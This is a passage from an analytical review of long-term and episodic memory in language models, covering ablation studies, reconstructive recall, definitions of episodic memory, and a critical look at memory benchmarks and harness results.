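Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the time signal but keeps the rest of the output. Setting $\alpha = 1.75$ raises a signal of strength 2 to 3.5. In some smaller follow-up tests, Pink and colleagues removed the head's whole contribution instead.

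| Test | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two passages, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Time signal removed | Accuracy down 10–15%, to near chance |
| Two passages, Llama 3.1 8B | Time signal multiplied by 1.75 | Accuracy up by as much as 9% |
| Two passages, Mistral 7B v0.2, 8,000-token text | Whole head removed | Accuracy from 60% to 50% |
| Two passages, Qwen2.5 7B, 8,000-token text | Whole head removed | Accuracy from 65% to 60% |
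| Four passages, Llama 3.1 8B, 500-word text | Head removed | Order score from 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Four passages, Llama 3.1 8B, 25,000-word text | Head removed | Order score from 0.31 to 0.11 |

The order score is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing. Pink and colleagues repeated the removal for every head in the 8B model, and only this one was necessary for high accuracy. Removing it hurt performance much less on the short text, which suggests that the model has other ways of ordering passages that are close together.

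This is strong evidence about how these models do one task, but the evidence that people do it the same way is much weaker, since nobody has removed a time signal from a reader's brain. Salehjahromi and colleagues note that researchers can silence selected groups of neurons in rodents, while drugs and electrical stimulation in people usually affect whole circuits. They suggest using models to produce hypotheses to test in animals. They also caution that a strong causal effect may mark an important step in a distributed process, so the head may not be where the model stores information about time.

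The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and the text stayed in their context window, whereas the human readers had to rely on long-term memory. The time code also depends on a passage's position in the window. If Tomás's assistant retrieves two old notes from external memory, they appear in the new window in the order the software sorted them. The attention head would presumably recover the software's order, which may not match the order of events, so the assistant needs dates in the notes to determine which event came first.

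### Recall as reconstruction

In all these proposals, retrieval returns stored states. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) instead models the brain as a system that stores much less and fills in the rest. The model resembles a RAG system, with the hippocampus as the searchable store and the neocortex as the language model, for which they use Mistral 7B. HippoRAG also borrows from the hippocampus, but it gives the language model the original passages, while the store in Spens and Burgess's model holds only a compressed version.

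For each of 500 short stories, software computes a "gist" vector that takes up one token of space in the model's input. It also stores a few of the phrases that the model predicts worst from that vector. To recall a story, the software finds the closest gist vector, and the language model writes out the story from that vector and the saved phrases. One story was about a girl's trip to an aquarium, with the surprising detail that she napped on the way. The reconstruction added that she liked the shark tank best, which was not in the original.

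Spens and Burgess simulate consolidation in the brain by training the language model on its own reconstructions, so errors build up. After this training, the model could answer questions without the store. When asked why a woman named Jane was late on her first day at work, it guessed a traffic delay before the training and answered that she overslept afterward. Training it on more stories then made it forget the earlier ones.

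The recalled stories were less concrete, detailed and specific than the originals, and consolidation made them even less so. People's accounts of events in their own lives also became vaguer when they retold them months later. This similarity is only moderately impressive, because a story compressed into one vector is bound to lose detail. The direction of the errors is more informative. Spens and Burgess trained each copy of the model on articles about one subject (politics, health, the universe, sport or nature), and then on a folk tale that Frederic Bartlett had used in a memory experiment. Each copy's version of the tale drifted towards the subject of its articles, much as Bartlett's students had changed the tale to fit what they knew of the world.

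The simulation shows that compression and guesswork can produce human-like distortions. It is weaker evidence about what neurons do, because the model's hippocampus is a variant of a Hopfield network, and in most simulations Spens and Burgess bypass it and use the stored sequences directly to save computation.

### Is attention too accurate to be a model of recall?

Pink and colleagues point out that attention has practically lossless access to the earlier text, whereas people lose a good deal of what they experience. If the sentence about Ana's allergy is in the context window, the assistant can copy it word for word. Tomás remembers that she can't eat nuts, but he may wrongly recall that she said so over dessert, when it was over the soup.

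Gershman and colleagues offer one possible reply, although they weren't answering this objection. They argue that people also keep most of what they store, and forget mainly because they can't find it. In one set of experiments, people studied several word lists and then had to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, but the length of the latest list made no difference, so the newer words hadn't pushed the older ones out. In another experiment, people learned where words belonged on a display. Over time they could place fewer words, but they placed the ones they remembered as precisely as before. Some memories also return after amnesia.

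These findings show that a lot of forgetting is failed retrieval, but not that people store everything. Gershman and colleagues say only that there is no decisive evidence of permanent loss, and a detail that never returns could be lost or just hard to retrieve.

Spens and Burgess would say that much of the loss happens at the start, when the brain reduces an event to its gist and a few surprising details. That answers the objection by changing the model. A language model given a compressed record can imitate human recall, but the resemblance then depends on the compression, and attention to a full text is still unlike human memory.

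The two accounts differ on whether a reminder could help Tomás. If he has only failed to retrieve the memory of the soup, a good enough reminder, such as its smell, should bring back the moment when Ana spoke. If his brain never stored that detail, no reminder will help, and he will keep filling the gap with what usually happens at dinners.

Models also do worse than the objection implies. Even with every word of the novel available, both Llama models could place passages only roughly in order, and their accuracy was close to chance when two passages were near each other.

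## Do models with added memory have episodic memory?

In most of the experiments so far, a model answered questions about a text that somebody gave it. An agent can also keep a record of what it did itself, which looks a good deal more like memory of a past event. Suppose Tomás's assistant can place orders, and adds a dated line to a log after every step:

- 14 March, 18:05: ordered a walnut cake from the bakery for Ana's birthday
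- 14 March, 18:20: Tomás wrote that Ana is allergic to nuts
- 14 March, 18:22: cancelled the walnut cake and ordered a lemon cake

A month later, in a new session, he asks why they changed the cake. The software retrieves the three lines, and the assistant gives the right reason and date. Whether it has remembered an episode depends on the definition of episodic memory, which differs among psychologists, animal researchers and AI engineers. The log fits some of these definitions better than others.

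### Awareness of having been there

Tulving first defined episodic memory in 1972, and later added the condition that a person relive the event. He called the awareness of having lived through an event autonoetic (self-knowing). A woman may know from a photograph that she went to the beach when she was two, yet remember nothing of it. She has a correct belief about a dated event in her own past, but by Tulving's later definition she has no episodic memory of it.

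The assistant is in much the same position. It answers by reading the log and would give the same answer if a different assistant had ordered the cakes and passed on the log. Salehjahromi and colleagues deny that language models have lived episodic memory, which they say includes an event's sensory, spatial, temporal and emotional context. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, likewise calls retrieved episodes "engineered records, not human recollections".

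This is partly true by definition, since Salehjahromi and colleagues label lived episodic memory a biological term. An agent with a camera could store pictures and sounds with each entry, which would meet more of their description but wouldn't show that the agent had experienced anything.

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which compares errors in language models with human psychopathology, adds that assistants don't integrate what they store about users into a continuously updating model of themselves. It also describes this memory as controlled by the user, which is no longer true of products that write their own summaries. But a summary of Tomás's tastes still describes Tomás rather than the assistant. The log of orders is a better candidate because it records what the assistant did, though it is very different from the life story into which people fit their memories.

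Asking the assistant doesn't help much, because its training data includes an enormous amount of text in which people describe their memories. It is likely to write "I remember ordering the cake" whether or not it is aware of anything.

The functional reply is to define episodic memory by what it does. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* treats it as an external memory that returns items according to their similarity to a cue. The log with an embedding search meets this definition, but so does a searchable collection of recipes, so the definition is too broad to pick out memory of events. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, treats episodic memory as something engineers can give agents and expects it to enable significant new capabilities. On this view, awareness makes no difference to whether the assistant can use its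 log to avoid ordering another walnut cake.

In *Elements of episodic memory*, Boyle and Blomkvist (2024) find that AI systems inspired by episodic memory have some of its key features, which seem to help them learn quickly, navigate and make strategic decisions. But they say that researchers still need to validate these systems as models of biological episodic memory.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, rejects the blanket claim that AI has no representations of events, but thinks nobody has shown that these representations are equivalent to human episodic memory. Artificial records need not involve autonoetic awareness, emotional importance or a continuous autobiography. That seems about right for the cake log, which records an event but hasn't been shown to involve anything more.

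### What, where and when

Long before anyone asked whether language models have episodic memory, researchers were studying the question in animals, which can't report what they are aware of. They looked for behaviour that depends on remembering what happened, where and when. In the best-known experiment, which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, scrub jays hid worms in one place and peanuts in another. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but some of these birds had learned that worms rot if buried for long.

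When those birds returned four hours after hiding the worms, they searched mainly where they had hidden them. After 124 hours, they searched mainly where they had hidden the peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food before the test, so the birds couldn't smell it. Jays that had always found fresh worms still looked for worms after the long delay. To choose as they did, the first birds had to combine what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like" because the experiment could not show whether the birds relived anything.

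Researchers also use the term "episodic-like memory" for infants, who can't describe their memories either. Adults remember nothing from infancy, but Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe (2025) argue in *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* that infants may still have at least a basic form of it. Pink and colleagues also apply the term to Llama models' memory for the order of text in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, although the text was still in the context window.

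The assistant can pass a test like the one given to the jays. If Tomás asks in April whether the rest of the lemon cake is safe to eat, it can combine the date in the log with its parametric knowledge that cake spoils. However, we learn less when the assistant passes than when the jays do, because the birds' choices were evidence of a memory nobody could see, while the assistant's log contains dates because a developer decided it should. A more useful test would measure whether the assistant still finds the right entries when the log holds hundreds of events that share people and places.

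### A benchmark of events in a book

*Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Houidi and Rossi, 2025) introduces a test of something close to episodic memory. It uses synthetic stories, so models can't know them from training. Each event in the stories is defined by its time, place, content, and the people or other entities involved. The model is given part of an event as a cue, such as a person and a place, and has to supply something else about the matching events. Sometimes no event matches, and the right response is to say so.

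Huet and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude models, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. Even the best models struggled, especially when questions involved several related events or complex relations of time and place. The texts were 10,000 to 100,000 tokens long, well within the context windows of the time.

Tan, Subagdja and Tan, in *ARTEM*, a paper from 2026, built a memory system for this benchmark and compared it with earlier results on one book of 200 chapters and 102,870 tokens. ARTEM's memory component, called STEM, gives each event a number for its time and three embeddings, for its place, its entities and its content. It compares a cue $I$ with a stored event $w$ separately for each kind of information:

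$$m = \frac{\sum_i \min(I_i, w_i)}{\sum_i I_i}$$

Suppose the cue for a place is (0.8, 0.4) and the stored place is (0.6, 0.5). The smaller number in each position is 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0. The cue's own numbers add up to 1.2, so the match is 1.0 divided by 1.2, or 0.83. STEM requires a match of at least 0.99 for a place, so it rejects this event. If no event passes every threshold in use, STEM returns nothing, whereas an ordinary embedding search returns the closest notes even when none is relevant. In the full ARTEM system, a language model with 14 billion parameters writes an answer from the events STEM retrieves.

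The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, grouped by the number of events that matched the cue. The last column is the average across groups, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| System | None | One | Two | 3–5 | 6 or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book in context | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
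| o1-mini, whole book in context | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| STEM alone | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ARTEM | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The fine-tuned model, the only one here with the new information in its weights, did best when exactly one event matched, but it invented an answer every time no event matched. By contrast, o1-mini's scores are what one would expect from a model that nearly always answers that no such event took place.

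On average, ARTEM did no better than GPT-4o with the whole book in its context window, though Tan and colleagues describe their system as superior. Matching GPT-4o with a much smaller model is still a decent result. ARTEM's average also leaves out 52 of the 600 questions, mostly because they exceeded a limit of 512 tokens. These were mainly questions with many matching events. If ARTEM had scored zero on all 52, its average would be 0.63.

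The scoring is lenient too. A judge, itself a language model, gives each correct event $j$ a score $s_j$ for how well the answer matches it. With $G$ correct events and $P$ events in the answer,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\min(P, G)}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{G}$$

and the final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose Ana came to three dinners, and a system lists all three plus five that never happened. Precision is 3/min(8, 3) = 1, recall is 1, and the answer gets full marks. Invented events cost nothing here, as long as the list also contains the real ones.

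The largest reported gain is on questions that ask for events in chronological order, where STEM scored 0.64, ARTEM 0.59 and the best of the older models, Gemini 2 Pro, 0.29. But these formulas count only which events a system names, not their order. If the older models' scores did depend on order, the comparison is unfair to them. STEM only has to sort the events by their stored times, which is a good solution for an agent with a dated log but has little in common with how people seem to put events in order.

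The benchmark defines events by four kinds of information, and STEM has a separate channel for each, so it was more likely to score well on this test than on the less orderly record of an agent's week of work. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on synthetic data. The older models in their comparison all date from early 2025 or before, so those models' scores are weak evidence about current ones.

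### Five properties for engineers

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wanted a definition that engineers could build towards. They chose five properties of human episodic memory:

- **Long-term storage:** the memory lasts, however much text the agent has processed since.
- **Explicit reasoning:** the agent can answer questions about the memory and reason with it.
- **Single-shot learning:** one exposure is enough.
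- **Instance-specific content:** the memory is of one particular occurrence.
- **Contextual relations:** it includes when, where and why the event happened.

In their scheme, human semantic memory has only the first two properties, procedural memory has only the first, and working memory has all but the first. A plain model's context window therefore has the same properties as working memory. Pink and colleagues argue that no existing method has all five properties, even though adding lasting storage to a context window should supply the missing one. The table below applies their list to the three ways of keeping information, using their judgments where those apply and results from earlier sections.

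| Property | Dated text log | Stored keys and values | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | Yes | Only if software saves them after the session | Yes for fine-tuning and editing; no for Titans or TTT-E2E |
| Explicit reasoning | Yes, after retrieval | Yes, after retrieval | Partly; models often fail to draw inferences from edited facts |
| Single-shot learning | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
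| Instance-specific content | Yes, with one entry per event | Yes | Sometimes, with distortions |
| Contextual relations | Only what the entries record | Partly; EM-LLM lost the order of events | Mostly no |

Pink and colleagues rate written stores lower. They mark ordinary RAG as failing on context and as unclear on single-shot learning and specific instances, largely because researchers hadn't tested it for those two. These ratings are fair for a database of text fragments without dates or sources, but too strict for the cake log, because the assistant wrote each line after a single event and timestamped it.

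Their paper contradicts itself on knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a model's weights. The table marks it as failing at single-shot learning, but the text describes it as learning from a single instance. An edit such as "Ana is allergic to nuts" does need only one example, but it keeps no record of the evening when Tomás mentioned the allergy.

Weights may also be able to hold an episode. Spens and Burgess argue that a model trained on a series of stories could support memory for particular events, and that it would also pick up general facts as a side effect of learning to reconstruct the stories. However, the distortions in their simulations count against this, as does forgetting that was steeper than expected in people.

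The log is weakest on contextual relations. The line from 18:22 records that the assistant cancelled the walnut cake, but not why. If the search returns only that line, the assistant can report what happened and when, but any reason it gives would be a guess. Developers can reduce this problem by having the assistant record its reasons or by having the search also return neighbouring entries.

In addition to the five properties, Pink and colleagues propose that agents periodically consolidate the contents of the store into the weights, so that they gain general knowledge and skills from single events. One of their reasons is that a store alone requires more resources as it grows. That is a serious problem for stored keys and values, but a weak argument against text, which takes up far less space. The stronger reason is that a growing log does not by itself make an agent better at its work.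 Consolidation might, if developers can do it repeatedly without damaging what the model already knows, which Pink and colleagues list as an open question.

### Choosing what to remember

People, unlike most logging software, are also selective about what they store and when they search for it. *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* explored why this might help. The researchers trained a network with an added memory to predict what would happen next in an environment where past situations sometimes recurred. The network learned to base retrieval partly on its uncertainty about what would happen next. Its later predictions were also better when it stored a memory at the end of an event and not in the middle.

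Most memory-augmented networks stored something at every step when *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* was published. The paper found that storing too often could make predictions worse, and its simulations suggest that selectivity matters most when a similar but misleading memory could lead to a serious mistake. The network was small and its environment was simple, so these results are only weak evidence about language models.

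The cake log shows how the same problem could arise in an agent. The assistant wrote the 18:05 entry partway through the event, and it was accurate at the time. If the software retrieves only that entry a year later, the assistant may conclude that Ana had walnut cake for her birthday and order another. An entry written at the end of the evening, "changed Ana's cake from walnut to lemon because of her nut allergy", would have prevented this mistake.

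## What can a model do with long-term memory that it could not do without?

A model without long-term memory can't answer any question about an earlier session, so no experiment is needed to show that memory helps. It is harder to measure how much a particular memory system adds, because that depends on what it is compared with. Most researchers compare it with giving the same model the entire saved history. That history is also stored outside the model, so these experiments compare two ways of using stored information.

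Long-term memory could help an assistant do at least four things: recall what a user said in earlier sessions, adapt to that user, reuse solutions it has already found, and stay consistent through a long task. Researchers have tested recall far more than the other three. The model's weights stay fixed in all the experiments below.

### Recall across sessions

The two most popular tests are LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo consists of ten synthetic conversations between pairs of people, each spread over as many as 35 sessions. According to *MemMachine* (2026), each conversation is 16,000 to 26,000 tokens long, and there are four kinds of answerable questions. The 841 single-hop questions might ask what a speaker is allergic to, and the 321 temporal questions might ask when she saw her doctor. Another 282 require combining several remarks, and 96 also require general knowledge, such as whether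 marzipan contains nuts. There are also 446 "adversarial" questions, which have no answer in the conversation.

*LongMemEval* (2024) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They test whether the system can find a fact, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. In the usual version, LongMemEval-S, each question has its own history, averaging about 115,000 tokens according to *LeanMem* (2026). MemoryAgentBench, a third test, released in 2025, has about 2,000 questions. Like LongMemEval, it tests recall without asking the model to act on what it recalls.

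The highest published scores on memory benchmarks are now above 90%, including the 95.6% that *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports on LongMemEval. But scores for the same system can vary widely. *AI memory benchmarks in 2026*, a page by the company that makes Mem0, gives Mem0 92.5% on LoCoMo, while *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) measured 57.7% with small GPT-5 models. *Mnemon* (2026) compares 15 systems using the same answering model, GPT-4.1-mini, so its figures are easier to compare with one another.

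| System | Source of the figures | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Mem0 | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| Mem0 | *Beyond the Context Window* | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| LycheeMemory V2 | Li and colleagues | 89.2% | 92.2% |
| Mnemon | *Mnemon* | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| MemOS | *Mnemon* | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Viking Memory | *Mnemon* | 69.3% | 61.1% |

LoCoMo's answer key is also unreliable. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) counted 99 errors in the key for the 1,540 answerable questions, or 6.4%. A system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% with a strict grader. The claimed score for Zep, another memory product, is higher than that, at 94.7%. The auditor appears to be a company in the same field. *LazyMem* (2026) mentions only 19 wrong reference answers, though its annotators were mainly checking the grader's verdicts.

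The grader is usually another language model. In the same audit, it accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. In *A-TMA* (2026), a human and a model judge agreed on only 72% of 50 LoCoMo answers when they could choose between correct, partly correct and incorrect. Human graders also make mistakes. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a question whose reference answer was a Sunday, although the conversation pointed to a Saturday. When the system answered Saturday, two people marked it wrong, while the model grader accepted it.

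Most LoCoMo scores also leave out the adversarial questions. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of these 446 questions have an empty reference answer, because the right response is to decline to answer. Without them, a system can get a high score even if it makes up facts about a user, such as a nut allergy the user never mentioned.

Both benchmarks measure reasoning as well as memory, as *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues. A better answering model can raise the score of a memory system that hasn't changed. The high scores show that these systems can find facts in old conversations, but a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence that one memory system is better than the other.

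### Would a longer context window do as well?

Some people argue that long context windows make memory systems unnecessary, because the software could save every transcript and put all of them into the window. Each comparison below tests one answering model, once with the whole history and once with a small selection from it. The last row averages word-overlap scores over the five kinds of LoCoMo question with equal weight, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies above it.

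| Test and answering model | Whole history | Selected memories | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-5-mini | 92.9% | 57.7% | Mem0 |
| LongMemEval, GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Mem0 |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 47.7% | ZenBrain |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini | 34.5 | 41.4 | Embedding search |

The first two rows come from *Beyond the Context Window*, where the memory system reduced histories of roughly 101,600 tokens to about 2,900 tokens of short facts, which helps explain why many answers were lost. The third comes from *ZenBrain* (2026), where the memory system did almost as well as the whole history with less than a hundredth of the input (963 tokens per question instead of 105,669).

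The last row is calculated from *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025). Almost all of memory's apparent advantage there comes from the adversarial questions, where the model with the full conversation often answered when it should have declined. On the other four kinds of question, the averages are 30.7 with search and 29.9 without. Llama 3.2 3B did much worse with search than with the full conversation on all four.

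*MemMachine* claims that models using memory systems score higher on LoCoMo than models given the full history, even when that history fits in the context window. It cites the 2024 paper that introduced LoCoMo, but models have become much better at handling long inputs since then. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of finding eight items in texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. Finding planted items is easier than much of what LongMemEval tests, but the old warning that models lose track of long texts is becoming less accurate.

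Some models still can't use a full history well. Given the whole LongMemEval history, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48.2%, about the same as GPT-5-mini with Mem0's short facts. Qwen3-8B could not be tested this way because the average history was longer than its context window.

The stronger argument for selecting memories is cost. Let $H$ be the number of tokens in the history, $B$ the number it takes to build the memory, and $m$ the number the model reads for each question. After $n$ questions, the whole history has cost $nH$ tokens and the memory system $B + nm$. The memory system is cheaper when

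$$n > \frac{B}{H-m}$$

*LeanMem* reports using about 118,000 tokens to build memory on LongMemEval-S with GPT-4.1-mini. With a history of 115,000 tokens and 4,000 tokens of memories per question, the right-hand side is about 1.06, so memory uses fewer total tokens from the second question on. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so a memory system has no chance to make up for the tokens it used to build memory. In a real product, Tomás might ask hundreds. However, a provider that keeps the key–value cache between his questions can reread the history with less computation than this formula assumes.

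The number of tokens the final model reads can also leave out reading done by other models. Mnemon gives its answering model only 3,800 tokens per question, but a cheaper model first reads between 35,000 and 73,000 tokens of records, which on LoCoMo is more than the entire conversation. The cheaper model costs about a tenth as much per token, so the total cost equals that of at least 7,300 tokens at the main model's price, roughly a third of the cost of having the main model read the whole conversation.

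The whole history eventually becomes too long for the context window. If Tomás's chats add 3,000 tokens a day, they total about 1.1 million after a year, more than many current windows can hold. For a few dozen sessions, though, giving a strong model the full transcripts is probably the better choice when accuracy matters more than cost. Developers of memory systems could make this easier to judge by always reporting how their systems compare with that approach. *ContextFact* (2026) includes the full history as a baseline but excludes it from the ranking on LoCoMo.

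### Adapting to one person

An assistant that can repeat Tomás's stated preferences may still give him advice that doesn't suit him. For example, he might always choose the cheaper of two good options without ever saying so. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in the LongMemEval benchmark is a fact that somebody stated in the conversation. A good score therefore doesn't show that a system has learned how a particular person reasons.

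One of the few direct comparisons uses PersonaMem v2, which tests personalisation. In *Beyond the Context Window*, GPT-5-mini with the full history beat the Mem0 system by 7.3 percentage points on this test, far less than the gaps of 35 and 33 points on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The gap is possibly smaller because people express a preference more than once, so it is more likely to survive compression than a detail mentioned in passing. Even here, Mem0 saved tokens but did not improve the answers.

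The usual scoring also gives too much credit to assistants that keep using old preferences. Suppose Tomás used to love marzipan but now says he is sick of it and prefers lemon. An assistant that suggests a lemon cake covered in marzipan has used the current preference, so a grader looking only for "lemon" would give it full marks. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a company blog post, proposes a score that also checks for information that should no longer appear. Three language models vote on each item. This seems a clear improvement for testing personal assistants, because their users often change their minds.

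### Reusing solved problems

Terranova and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from its earlier answers. They had each model answer 199 questions about one LoCoMo conversation, showed it the correct answers, and asked it to write a short reflection on each attempt. The software stored each question with the model's answer, the correct answer and the reflection. For each of 1,787 questions about the other nine conversations, the software then added the three most similar past attempts to the context window, along with ten relevant remarks.

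They call this store of past attempts episodic memory and the search through past remarks semantic memory. The names are a bit confusing, because the remarks are dated records of particular occasions, which a psychologist would more readily call episodic. The past attempts are more like solved exercises in a textbook. In their study, procedural memory means that the model rewrites its own instructions after seeing its mistakes.

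Adding past attempts to the search raised GPT-4o mini's score on questions the study labels multi-hop from 31.8 to 40.7, but lowered its score on adversarial questions from 84.3 to 77.6. Its average over all five kinds of question rose only from 41.4 to 42.9, and input per question grew from 649 tokens to 969. Llama 3.2 3B gained more, while Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse on three of the five kinds.

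Some of the improvement may come from matching the expected length of answers rather than from solving problems better. The study scored answers by the words they shared with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer lost points. Past examples show the model how short its answers should be. A second test, on summaries of meeting transcripts, also suggests that length matters. The reference summaries were long, but the original prompt asked for concise answers. When Llama 3.2 3B rewrote its instructions, its score rose from 8.9 to 20.5.

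On LoCoMo, the same method cut GPT-4o mini's single-hop score from 30.0 to 15.6. The rewritten instructions stuck too closely to the examples the model had seen. The study left the stored attempts unchanged after the first conversation, so it doesn't show what would happen if an agent kept adding to them for months.

Reusing solutions should help more when the agent can check that they work. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, an agent writes a critique after each attempt at a task. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. GPT-4 without it solved 80%. Part of the gain probably came from retrying the same problem rather than applying a lesson to a new one.

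Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saves working programs and uses them to build new ones, comes closer to showing an ability that depends on long-term memory. People usually cite a 15.3-fold increase in how fast it unlocks new tools. Du attributes this increase to the saved programs in one passage of his survey, but describes it in a table as a comparison with earlier Minecraft agents. Those agents also differed from Voyager in other ways, so we can't tell from this figure how much the saved programs contributed.

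### Staying consistent through a long task

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, the agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in a later one. Other tasks involve planning a group trip as more travellers join, searching the web as the user adds conditions, and proving results from research papers one lemma at a time. The average task has about seven sessions and 57 actions.

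The same model, GPT-5-mini, did the tasks with each kind of memory. The table gives the share of tasks it completed and, in the last row, the average time per session.

| | Whole history | Embedding search | Mem0 | Letta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (150 tasks) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel (270) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search (221) | 6% | 23% | 24% | 16% |
| Mathematics (40) | 21% | 25% | 18% | 11% |
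| Physics (20) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Seconds per session | 74 | 107 | 115 | 133 |

Memory helped a lot in web search, where the records of a task average more than 120,000 tokens. Eight of the nine memory and search systems did better than giving the model the whole history. In formal reasoning, the five memory agents averaged 16% in mathematics and 33% in physics, both lower than with the whole history, and simple search did about as well as the whole history. These results, from He et al.'s own table, don't support their claim that external memory gave consistent gains in formal reasoning. The physics results are also uncertain, since the difference between 50% and 25% is five tasks.

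The paper's overall averages give the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks. On those averages, the whole history scores 16% and embedding search scores 20%. If every task counts equally, the whole history scores about 5% and embedding search about 10%, and almost all of that difference comes from the web search tasks.

No agent completed any of the travel tasks, so the researchers also measured the share of the travellers' conditions that each plan met. Plans made with the whole history met 52%, those made with embedding search met 50%, and those made with Mem0 met only 24%. A request such as "dinner with Rebecca on the second day" requires the exact restaurant and time, which a short summary can easily omit. The choice of model seems to matter even more. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, every type of store scored between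 2.6% and 4.0%.

Every version of the agent in MemoryArena had some access to earlier sessions, so the test shows which way of carrying information forward works best, but not how much worse an agent with no record would do. In the shopping and travel tasks, the tested versions did so badly that an agent with no record could hardly do worse.

### A contrast on ARC-AGI-3

A larger effect appeared within single tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, a program that runs it, passes it each new screen and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

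The model had some memory under both harnesses, so the extra 37 points don't measure the difference between having memory and having none. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. In one game, Astra's notes included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a shorthand it had made up for moving coloured parts. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

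OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem two months earlier with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness showed Sol its past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

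The headline figures for Astra come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it moves. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
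| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The second harness performed better and cost less at every setting, and the amount of reasoning made little difference. This is strong evidence that a model does better in a long task when it keeps the thoughts behind its earlier moves. But the published figures compare harnesses that differ in both retained reasoning and compaction, so they don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness put Astra in conditions it wasn't trained for, and a model trained to rely on its own notes might lose less.

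The retained reasoning and summaries went back into Astra's context window during the same game, and the weights didn't change, so none of this shows that Astra remembers anything from one session to the next.

### What a model could compute in principle

There is also a mathematical limit on what a model can compute without long-term memory. A model that reads a limited number of tokens, and always gives the same output for the same input, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine can't solve some simple problems for inputs of every size. For example, it can't check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth, because it eventually runs out of states to keep count of the open brackets.

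Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a read–write store removes this limit. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a table of rules and an endless tape of symbols. At each step, it reads the symbol at its current position and looks up a rule

$$f(q, \sigma) = (\sigma', m, q')$$

where $q$ is the machine's current state and $\sigma$ the symbol it reads. The rule gives the symbol $\sigma'$ to write, the direction $m$ to move, and the next state $q'$. A universal Turing machine can run any program if the program is written on its tape. Schuurmans used one with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

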